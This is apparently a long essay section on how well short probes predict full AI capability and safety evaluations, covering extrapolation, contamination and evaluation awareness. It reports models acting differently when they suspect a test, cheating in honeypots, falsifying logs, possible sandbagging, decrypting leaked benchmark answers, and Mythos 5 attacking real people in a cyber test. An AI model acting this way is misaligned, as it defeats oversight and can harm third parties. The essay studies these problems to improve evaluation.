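Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this kind of extrapolation on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, and their forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose that example to illustrate a large error, but it's still a bad result for an extrapolation of less than tenfold.

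Schwarzer and Niekum separate the error into parts. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to push the forecast up, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were usually too high. A bend in the line can push the forecast up or down. A rare kind of request missing from the sample pushes it down, and no forecaster can correct for this if common requests carry little information about the rare kind.

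The choice of requests probably explains much of the disagreement. For each substance, Jones and colleagues generated all the requests from one prompt, so the small and large sets contained much the same kinds of request. Real users' requests are more varied. Similarly, landmarking gave good results on datasets from one generator and poor ones on real data.

Deployment would also require extrapolating much further than in either test. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 requests to a billion takes six. They argue that this extends the line only a little further, but a slight bend in the line causes a larger error the further it is extended, and new kinds of request are more likely to appear. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the model.

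Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model guards a password, and by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

Another obstacle is that measuring an elicitation probability of 0.0001 by brute force takes tens of thousands of replies to a single request. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, collect its harmful replies, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to produce a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a reply. The method needed 10 to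 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities near 0.0001.

That would help a developer test chat replies, but it requires access to the model's internals. It also seems unlikely to work soon for long agent tasks. AISI ran each model ten times on its network attack, which is far too few to measure a small probability on even one task.

### What a single run leaves out

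Rare failures also matter on tasks that a model can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 86% (range 80.5–92.4%). Yet each of the five could solve every family when given several chances.

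Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so the 86% doesn't describe easy questions in general. The exam also tests ability, not conduct. But the gap between the two scores matters for any probe that testers run only once.

Suppose Model A always complies with the same three of 100 harmful requests and refuses the rest, while Model B has a 3% chance of complying with each request. A probe that tries each request once would show a refusal rate of about 97% for both. Over four runs, Model A would refuse 97 requests in all four runs, but Model B would refuse only about 89 in all four. This difference matters because an attacker can try again. An attacker who tries any one request 100 times has a 95% chance of getting Model B to comply at least once, while Model A would still refuse 97 of the requests.

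A capability probe should record whether any of several runs succeeded, since one success demonstrates the ability. A safeguard has to hold every time, so a probe of refusals should record whether any run failed.

With a budget of 100 runs, asking 100 different questions once each will usually give a better estimate of the average score than asking 25 questions four times each, but only the repeats can distinguish Model A from Model B. Even four repeats can't establish that a model is reliable on a particular question. By the exact form of the rule of three, four runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

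## Models unlike those the predictor was fitted on

Repeating a probe reduces chance error, but it doesn't help if the predictor's rule no longer holds for the new model. Suppose the calibration models scored between 20 and 60 on a probe. The predictor can interpolate between known results for a new model that scores 45, but its prediction for one that scores 85 is right only if the same rule holds far above that range. A model that scores 45 can still differ from the calibration models, for instance because its developer trained it on different material, and the rule may not hold for it either.

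A new frontier model may differ from the calibration models in both ways.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

The regression method of Bowyer and colleagues beat its competitors on ordinary held-out models. They also tested it on models stronger than those it was fitted on. For each of seven ability benchmarks from a public leaderboard, they sorted the models by score, drew 30 calibration models from the weakest 50% or 70%, and predicted the scores of the top 30% from a tenth of the questions. The table gives average errors in points and rank correlations for five of the methods.

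| Method | Error, similar models | Error, fitted on weakest 70% | Error, fitted on weakest 50% | Rank correlation, similar models | Rank correlation, fitted on weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on selected questions | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Anchor Points | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Item response theory | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Plain average over random questions | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
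| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Of the five methods, the regression had the smallest error on models similar to those it was fitted on, but the largest when it was fitted on the weakest half of the models. Only AIPW did better than the plain average, and its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

The regression probably fails for two reasons. First, it tends to use questions of medium difficulty for the calibration models. A much stronger model passes nearly all of these, so its probe score doesn't show how much stronger it is. Second, regression pulls predictions towards the average of the models it was fitted on. Bowyer and colleagues saw this even on ordinary held-out models, where predictions were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest.

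The paper doesn't report whether its predictions for stronger models were too high or too low. The root mean square error was 11.4 points, only 8% more than the average absolute error of 10.5. If the errors had followed a bell curve centered on zero, the difference would have been about 25%. Most predictions therefore seem to have been wrong by similar amounts, as they would be if the method underrated nearly every strong model. On a test of a dangerous ability, such underrating would cause the method to miss models that have the ability.

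### Why AIPW holds up

AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) is the method that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt proposed for stronger models after finding that other methods fail on them. It works as follows:

1. Run the new model on *n* random questions from a benchmark of *N*.
2. Using those *n* questions, fit a regression that predicts the new model's result on a question from the calibration models' results on it.
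3. Apply the regression to all *N* questions, and average its predictions separately for the probe questions and the unused ones.
4. Correct the new model's average on the probe:

estimate = probe average + ((N − n) / N) × (average prediction on unused questions − average prediction on probe questions)

Suppose the new model passes 70% of 100 random questions from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression's predictions average 70% on those questions but 66% on the other 900, which suggests that the sampled questions were slightly easier than the rest. The correction is 0.9 × (66 − 70) = −3.6, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 66.4%.

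The other methods fit a relationship between older models' probe results and their full scores, and assume that the new model follows it. AIPW fits its regression to the new model's own answers and uses the older models' results only to estimate which questions are hard. If those results don't show which questions are hard for the new model, the regression predicts about the same score for every question, so the correction is close to zero and the estimate is close to the plain average. If the regression predicts 5 points too high on every question, the error cancels out in the subtraction.

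This protection makes AIPW less accurate than the selected questions on models like those the predictor was fitted on, where its error was 2.4 points and theirs was 1.5. AIPW also needs a random sample of the target's own questions, so it doesn't work for a proxy probe or for a target that consists of one long task.

### Unfamiliar families and later models

Testing a predictor on a new family of models reduced its accuracy much less than testing it on stronger models than it was fitted on. When Bowyer and colleagues held out all the models from one developer, such as Google or Meta, the regression's average error was 1.5 points, the same as for models similar to those it was fitted on. The probes were subsets of the target evaluation, so the held-out models were still answering the target's own questions.

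Proxy probes seem to suffer more. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, picks a few whole benchmarks and predicts a model's scores on the others by linear regression. His recommended method, facility location, chooses the set A that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σⱼ max r(i, j), taking the maximum over the benchmarks i in A

Here r(i, j) is the correlation between benchmarks *i* and *j*, with negative values counted as zero. A high sum means that every benchmark correlates strongly with at least one of the few that the developer runs.

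When the method chose five benchmarks, holding out a whole family of models lowered R² on eight of 11 collections of results. R² fell by 0.02 on the subjects of MMLU, 0.15 on a set of tests for text-embedding models (which turn text into numbers for search), and 0.34 on HELM Lite, a small general collection. R² also varied widely between families. On the text-embedding tests, it was 0.87 for one developer's models and 0.32 for another's. The method chose almost the same benchmarks each time, so the models themselves must have differed from those the predictor was fitted on.

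Smola also fitted the predictor on older models and tested it on later ones. At first sight the results are reassuring.

| Collection | Older models | Later models | R² on random splits | R² on later models | R² against the later models' own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 30 | 61 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Text-embedding tests | 263 | 57 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data, split at January 2025 | 119 | 158 | 0.41 | 0.64 | −0.96 |

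On two of the three collections, R² was higher for later models than for random ones. But R² compares the predictor's errors with the errors from always guessing an average, and the usual calculation here uses the older models' average. Suppose older models averaged 40 on a benchmark and three later ones score 70, 75 and 80. A predictor that gives 75 for all three has an R² of 0.99, because guessing 40 would be much less accurate. If R² is calculated with the later models' own average, which is also 75, it is 0.

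The last column makes that change. On Epoch AI's data, where later models scored far above earlier ones, the predictor correctly gave the later models higher scores but predicted the differences among them worse than a constant guess would. None of the other selection methods had an R² above zero there either. Each row uses a single split by date, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, anyone who reports R² for newer models should say which average they used.

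### Fourteen models and 60,000 questions

A predictor can also fail on a new model because the link it relies on was a coincidence. The risk is greatest when researchers search a large pool of questions with few calibration models. PACE, for example, used 14 calibration models, and the benchmarks in its pool have 59,714 questions in total, according to the sizes Song and colleagues list.

About 420 of 60,000 questions would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 with the target by luck alone. This assumes that seven of the 14 models pass each question, that no two models tie on the target, and that passing has nothing to do with the target score. There are 3,432 equally likely ways to choose which seven models pass. In 24 of them, or 0.7%, the rank correlation is at least 0.7 or at most −0.7, and both count because PACE ignores the sign.

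PACE's probe needs only 100 questions. Chance alone could produce four times that many questions that seem to predict the target, and about 35 of them would perfectly separate the seven best models on the target from the seven worst.

The chance of reaching 0.7 is between 0.5% and 0.8% for any question that 3 to 11 of the models pass, but a question that nearly all of them pass or fail can't reach it. If half the pool is that easy or that hard, the expected number falls to about 210. Using the 44,000 questions mentioned earlier instead of 60,000 would alone lower it to about 310.

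Similarity between models raises the number. The 14 models come from eight developers. In the extreme case where each developer's models all give the same results, the 14 count as only eight, and the chance rises to 4 in 70, which corresponds to about 3,400 questions. The true number is probably between the two extremes.

Most real questions partly measure general ability, so they aren't pure noise. Song and colleagues also chose the questions again for each held-out model, so questions that predicted well by chance can't have inflated the reported accuracy by much. But some of those questions may remain in the finished probe, and there is no reason to expect them to work on a new kind of model. Wang and colleagues saw a similar coincidence in a trade-off that appeared with seven models and vanished with 18.

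Smola found that a small panel of models can make benchmark prediction look more accurate than it is. One of his collections has 83 models and 49 benchmarks, with about two-thirds of the scores missing. If the correlations estimated from it had been exact, five chosen benchmarks would have predicted the rest with an R² of 0.76. On held-out models, the actual R² was −0.09, and no selection method was significantly better than choosing benchmarks at random. For MMLU, with 5,452 models and complete scores, the expected and actual R² were both 0.92.

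### When every calibration model scores zero

Fitting a predictor requires target results that differ between calibration models. If every calibration model scores zero on the target, many different rules fit the data equally well. The table shows two invented S-shaped curves that convert a probe score into a success rate on the target.

| Probe score | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
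| 40 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 70 | 99% | 1.8% |

If no calibration model scores above 50 on the probe, a few runs per model would almost certainly produce zero successes under either curve. But for a new model that scores 70, one curve predicts near-certain success and the other near-certain failure. More calibration models of the same strength wouldn't show which curve is right.

This problem arose in AISI's tests of cyberattack ability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a weakly defended network described earlier. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while both Astra models solved it in every completed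 run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so a member of the public might not be able to get the same results.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. Eleven successes in 11 runs imply a true success rate of at least 76%, with 95% confidence. For a predictor fitted on GPT-5.6 Sol and weaker models, every training score would have been zero. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", so expert judgement was no better.

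Something similar happened on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The difference between scores of 0.2% and 0.8% may come down to a little luck, so a predictor had almost nothing to fit in the March results.

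Partial credit can help with this problem. If testers record how many steps each model completes before it gets stuck, two models that both fail may still get different scores. This suits "The Last Ones", which has a set sequence of 32 steps. Partial credit is harder to assign on Zero Energy, which has no planted route, because a model may find a path that nobody had divided into steps.

### Did shorter cyber tests signal the jump?

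Irregular gave both short and long cyber tests to the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so their short and long results can be compared. The first three rows of the table show average success rates on the short "atomic" challenges. The FrontierCyber row shows the share of 226 challenges solved, which involve attacking real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
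| Short: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Real targets (FrontierCyber) | 15% | 38% |
| AISI's Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

The short challenges gave little indication of how much Astra would improve on GPT-5.6 Sol. On two of the three kinds, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored close to the maximum, so Astra could gain at most 6 and 15 points. On the third, evasion, there was plenty of room to improve, but the score hardly changed. These results alone suggested a modest improvement.

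Success rates on the longer tests more than doubled. That is good evidence that something important had changed, but nobody could have predicted from it that the success rate on Zero Energy would go from 0% to 100%. The longer tests are also much more like a full safety evaluation than a short probe. Some FrontierCyber challenges require a model to discover a flaw that nobody knew about.

FrontierCyber also gives a reason to be cautious about filling the gap with easier versions of a task. Irregular grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. If experts can't reliably tell which tasks will be easier for a model, their easier versions may not provide the early successes that a predictor needs.

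OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below "Critical". In its early warning about Astra, it said only that the model's preliminary results were too strong to rule out "Critical". OpenAI could say this without predicting a score, because it only needed early results that were clearly better than the previous model's.

### Training that changes one ability

As discussed earlier, extra training on one ability can make a proxy probe stop predicting its target. Removing training material can have the same effect.

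To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. A predictor that had learned the usual relation between programming and hacking scores would probably have predicted a score near 90%, because a programming probe would not reveal that the material had been removed.

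The previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, and the new one gained 48 points even though the removal of training material lowered its score by 9.5 points. A probe of general ability would therefore have correctly predicted a sharp rise in hacking skill and been wrong only about the exact level, which it would have overestimated, the more cautious error. Moonshot has also published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so other people could train it on the missing material. The higher prediction might then be closer to what a determined attacker could get from it.

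Extra training on cyberattacks would be more worrying, because the predictor could miss the rise in hacking ability. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PACE's errors may grow for models with a substantially different architecture or training method. A developer knows what it trained its own model on, so it can treat a prediction with suspicion after such a change, but outside testers often don't have this information.

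### Refitting and ranking

Defenders of short probes can argue that refitting the predictor often and using it only to rank models would avoid much of this problem. Song and colleagues recommend refreshing the calibration models periodically, and the extrapolation test partly supports this. When Bowyer and colleagues drew calibration models from the weakest 70% instead of the weakest 50%, the regression's error fell from 10.5 points to 7.6, which was still more than twice the error of a plain average over random questions.

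Ndzomga tested regular refitting. Each time a new agent arrived, he reselected the tasks and refitted the predictor using only earlier agents. With the best way of choosing tasks, rank correlation averaged 0.90 and R² 0.71. When he held out one agent at a time and used all the others, including later ones, the figures were 0.95 and 0.90. Refitting therefore kept the rankings good, but the predicted scores were noticeably less accurate.

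It also requires full results for recent models, which take weeks to produce. And it can't help predict a jump in the first model that shows one. Adding Astra's results on Zero Energy to the data will help with the next model, but those results didn't exist when Astra's had to be predicted.

Predicted rankings are more robust than predicted scores, though not under all conditions. In the extrapolation test, the regression's rank correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.65, while the correlation using random questions stayed at 0.88. The top models could still be ranked, but less accurately with questions chosen to separate weaker models. Ndzomga's good results came from a setting where agents arrived one by one and the predictor could be updated along the way.

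A correct ranking may also omit important differences between models. In Irregular's comparison, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on every test, though by only a point on evasion. The order alone did not show that one model would always solve Zero Energy and the other never would.

Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark again to check for drift and at major capability transitions. That seems right, but a developer has to recognise a transition before running the full evaluation. One simple sign is that a new model scores above every calibration model on the probe, or close to the maximum, since any prediction is then an extrapolation. Astra's perfect scores on two kinds of short challenge would have been such a sign. They were a good reason to test it on Zero Energy, though they couldn't predict how it would do.

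## Models that recognise the probe or were trained on it

A predictor can also go wrong because the model, or its developer, has responded to the test itself. There are three ways this can happen:

- *Leakage* means that the probe's questions or answers got into the model's training data, so the model may remember answers instead of working them out.
- *Optimising for the probe* means that the developer trained the model on similar tasks, or picked the version with the best probe score, without training on the questions themselves.
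- *Recognition* means that the model suspects it is in a test, and it harms prediction if the model then behaves differently.

Fresh questions of the same kind help to show why a model did well on the probe. If it memorised the answers, it does worse on the fresh questions. If it practised similar tasks, it does about as well, but may be no better at the target evaluation. If it behaved well because it suspected a test, it will probably do so again when the fresh questions look just as artificial.

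### Leaked questions

Suppose leakage adds 15 points to a new model's probe score, and none of the calibration models had seen the questions. The table uses two invented predictors: target = 0.8 × probe for hacking, and target = 0.8 × probe + 16 for refusals.

| | Probe, no leak | Probe, leak | Predicted target, no leak | Predicted target, leak | Developer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved (%) | 50 | 65 | 40 | 52 | Dangerous above 45 |
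| Harmful requests refused (%) | 80 | 95 | 80 | 92 | Safe above 90 |

Both predictions rise by 0.8 × 15 = 12 points. If the predictions without the leak are right, the hacking result is a false alarm and the refusal result is a miss.

The prediction error depends on how much the new model gained from leakage compared with the calibration models. If the calibration models had all gained 15 points too, the fitted hacking predictor would subtract those points from every model's score. For a new model that had never seen the questions, it would then predict 0.8 × (50 − 15) = 28 instead of 40. An underestimate like this could cause evaluators to miss a dangerous ability.

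In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared models' scores on the original questions from four ability benchmarks with their scores on paraphrases, and separately on newly written equivalents. To check the method, they used small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. These models scored on average 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after a correction for paraphrases that were harder than the originals. A single training pass through the questions added 6.2 points.

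Gaps that large were rare among 47 publicly released models. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark combinations stood out in both comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, at 16.4 points against paraphrases and 6.1 against new questions. With the predictors above, those gaps would raise a prediction by about 13 and 5 points, respectively.

The ranking of the public models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.997 between original and paraphrased questions and 0.972 between original and new ones. But one model deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places when Xiao and Cheng scored it on paraphrases. A developer therefore can't assume from a stable overall ranking that their own model's rank would hold.

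The study compared each public model's gap with the typical public model's, so it can't show how much leakage raised all the models' scores. The models are also old, and Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that reinforcement learning can hide memorisation from checks like theirs. Rewording the questions doesn't always reveal leakage either. Models trained on the paraphrases scored 33.4 points higher on them than on new questions, but comparing originals with paraphrases flagged none of these models.

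Short probes may be especially prone to training-data contamination. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones written by specialists. The score on a proxy probe made of short public questions could therefore be inflated when the score on the longer target evaluation isn't. When the probe is a subset of a benchmark, the whole benchmark may have leaked. The probe could then predict the benchmark score correctly while both scores overstate the model's ability.

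*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and finds that keeping the test questions private addresses only one of them. For instance, an agent with web access can still come across answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes this happening on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Its answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

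### Optimising for the probe

A short probe is easy to run on many versions of a model during training, so developers can easily optimise for it by accident. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions, each of which would pass 50% of all such tasks, and runs a probe of 100 tasks on each. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 59% on average, although the version that gets it is no better than the others. Running the top-scoring version on fresh tasks removes this bias.

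Fresh tasks can't correct for practice, however. Xiao and Cheng's controls included two models trained only on a benchmark's official training questions, which anyone may use. These models did about as well on paraphrases of the test questions as on the originals. That is the right result for a leakage check, but it means the check can't detect practice. If practice raises a model's hacking probe score from 50 to 65 but its target score only from 40 to 43, the predictor will give 52 for the target, and the model will still score about 65 on fresh versions of the probe.

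To detect this, a developer needs a different test of the same ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares benchmarks to check for inflated scores after a benchmark's release. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that models with similar scores can differ substantially in how credibly those scores represent general ability. A predictor that uses only the scores would make similar predictions for such models.

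### How often models suspect a test

Current models often suspect that they are in a test, but the published figures count different things.

| Model | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluations it correctly identified | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed its suspicion | 2.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Its score for evaluation awareness | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which recognition seemed to shape a choice | 43% |
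| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Test runs in which it considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from AISI's tests, as reported in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) attributes the Kimi score to Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. AISI published its findings on Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The 96% figure appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

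*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the 43% from Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence connected recognition to a concrete choice or action. The rate was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

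The 96% and the 43% are compatible because they come from different tests, and a model's reasoning can include the possibility that it is being tested without this changing its behaviour.

A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it recognises an evaluation. Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations more often than its predecessor (80% against 72%) but disclosed its suspicion much less often (2.3% against 11%). Anthropic also describes Mythos 5's recognition of evaluations as significant and not always verbalised.

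Researchers therefore also study models' internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of six models. Given one evaluation prompt and one deployment prompt, the classifier could tell which was which more than 70% of the time for every model. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that similar classifiers for Llama 3.3 70B correctly labelled current safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that the model already represents these as artificial. But the classifiers may partly be detecting ordinary differences in wording, and a model needn't act on a distinction that its activations contain.

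### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a *honeypot*, a test environment that offers a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

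In another experiment, Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. This is fairly direct evidence that recognising the test had been improving its behaviour, although suppressing those features may have changed other things too.

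Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction when they studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models handled these worse in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, so a safety probe of this kind would tend to give false alarms.

Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to the results. Correctly describing what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially in one direction, and an incorrect description shifted them in the other. The gap between the two was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, a model that infers it is being graded on finishing the task might ignore a warning that it would act on in real use.

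This may explain why peralice's added line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The line stated that the benchmark measured agent behaviour, which strongly hints at the objective. The two results are therefore compatible, though the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 shows that which model is used also matters.

A model may reason more about tests without behaving better. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI followed its model o3 through part of its training. In one test, the model answers a survey privately and then must give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about possible oversight outside the scenario, but its rate of misconduct fluctuated with no significant net change.

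In another test, on falsifying logs, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of samples late in this part of training to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well without reasoning about grading or oversight, or only learned to stop writing that reasoning down.

A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues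 recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Recognition could affect capability tests as well, because a model might deliberately underperform and so cause a miss.

### When recognition spoils a prediction

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *r* of cases. It misbehaves at rate *m* when it suspects a test and at rate *u* when it doesn't. The overall rate is then

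misconduct = r × m + (1 − r) × u.

A model might misbehave in 10% of runs when it suspects a test (*m*) and 40% when it doesn't (*u*). If it suspects a test in 80% of runs of a short, artificial probe but only 30% of runs of a realistic target evaluation, it will misbehave in 16% of the probe runs and 31% of the target runs. The misbehaviour rate on the probe is then about half the rate on the target.

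A predictor can correct for this if the calibration models have a similar gap, but the correction may not work for the next model. A predictor fitted on models like Fable 5.1, which barely reacted to peralice's added line, would have made poor predictions for Fable 5.2. If the model recognises the probe and the target equally often, the probe can predict the target well even though both understate misconduct in real use.

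No published study appears to compare recognition on a short probe with recognition on the long evaluation it is meant to predict. In OpenAI's figures for o3, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests over the same period of training. This suggests that models are less likely to recognise capability probes, although broader reasoning about grading and oversight increased on both kinds of test.

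That broader reasoning is rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. These figures come from different models and leave out any reasoning the models didn't write down, so they can't be compared exactly with the test results. But the difference is large enough to make it doubtful that artificial tests show how models behave in ordinary use.

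peralice's results include a possible example of a misleading probe. On a benchmark made largely of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In less obvious situations, though, it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did. A short honeypot probe would have predicted an improvement that may not extend to other tasks.

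Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help when the model recognises them as tests. Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime (system card, quoted in Willison 2025). The set consisted of many variants of three basic scenarios, and the model often said it recognised them as tests. Anthropic expected recognition to be high across all the variants, even where the model didn't mention it.

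More realistic probes are more promising. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, takes real conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them from a fixed point. According to a reply in the paper's online discussion, models showed less suspicion in simulations without tools than in real deployment. The reply suggests that tool errors and other surprises in real use make models suspicious.

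Confirming that a probe is realistic enough is harder. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that validating any measure of recognition, including one based on a model's internal activity, requires deployment data. Before release, a developer has such data only for earlier models.

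## Which decisions a prediction can support

An imperfect prediction can still be good enough for some decisions. Ranking ten models for a report requires much less accuracy from a probe than deciding that a new model needs no full safety evaluation. Choosing which models to evaluate fully and watching one model for changes during training require an intermediate level of accuracy.

### Ordering models

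A predictor can order models correctly if it gets the differences between them roughly right, even if all its scores are too high.

Suppose a predictor's mean absolute error is 3.8 points, PACE's average over four targets. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is 3.8 × √(π/2), or about 4.8 points. If two models' errors are also independent, the error in the predicted difference between them has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2, or about 6.8 points. When the predictions are 2 points apart, the model with the higher prediction has about a 62% chance of scoring higher. For a 90% chance, the predictions must be about 9 points apart.

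The costly error is reversing two models that really differ. Most reversals involve models with nearly equal scores, and these usually do little harm.

### Choosing which models to evaluate fully

A developer with many models, or many versions of one, may use a probe to decide which get the full evaluation. The predictor then needs high recall, meaning it catches most of the dangerous models. Missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, which wastes one evaluation.

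The developer can reduce misses by setting the alarm line below the danger threshold. If the threshold is 50 and prediction errors have a standard deviation of 4.8, an alarm line at 50 would miss half of the models with a true score of exactly 50, because half of their predictions would fall below it. A line at 40 would miss only about 2% of them, but would also flag about 15% of the models with a true score of 35.

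The expected cost per model is

probe cost + share sent on × cost of the full evaluation.

In an invented example, a probe costs $1,000 per model, a full evaluation costs $100,000, and 20% of models go on to full evaluation. The average cost is then $21,000 per model, compared with $100,000 for evaluating every model fully. Making the probe free would save another $1,000 per model, while making it accurate enough to send on only 10% would save another $10,000, so accuracy is worth more here than a lower price.

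The probe pays for itself if it lets the developer skip the full evaluation for more than 1% of models. If the developer fully evaluates every flagship model anyway, the probe adds $1,000 to the cost for those models, and its benefit is an earlier answer.

### Tracking a model during training

Tracking requires the probe to detect a change within one training run. A constant error cancels out, as it does in ordering, unless training changes the relation between probe and target. A late alarm is the most serious error, because staff may already be using the model with too little protection.

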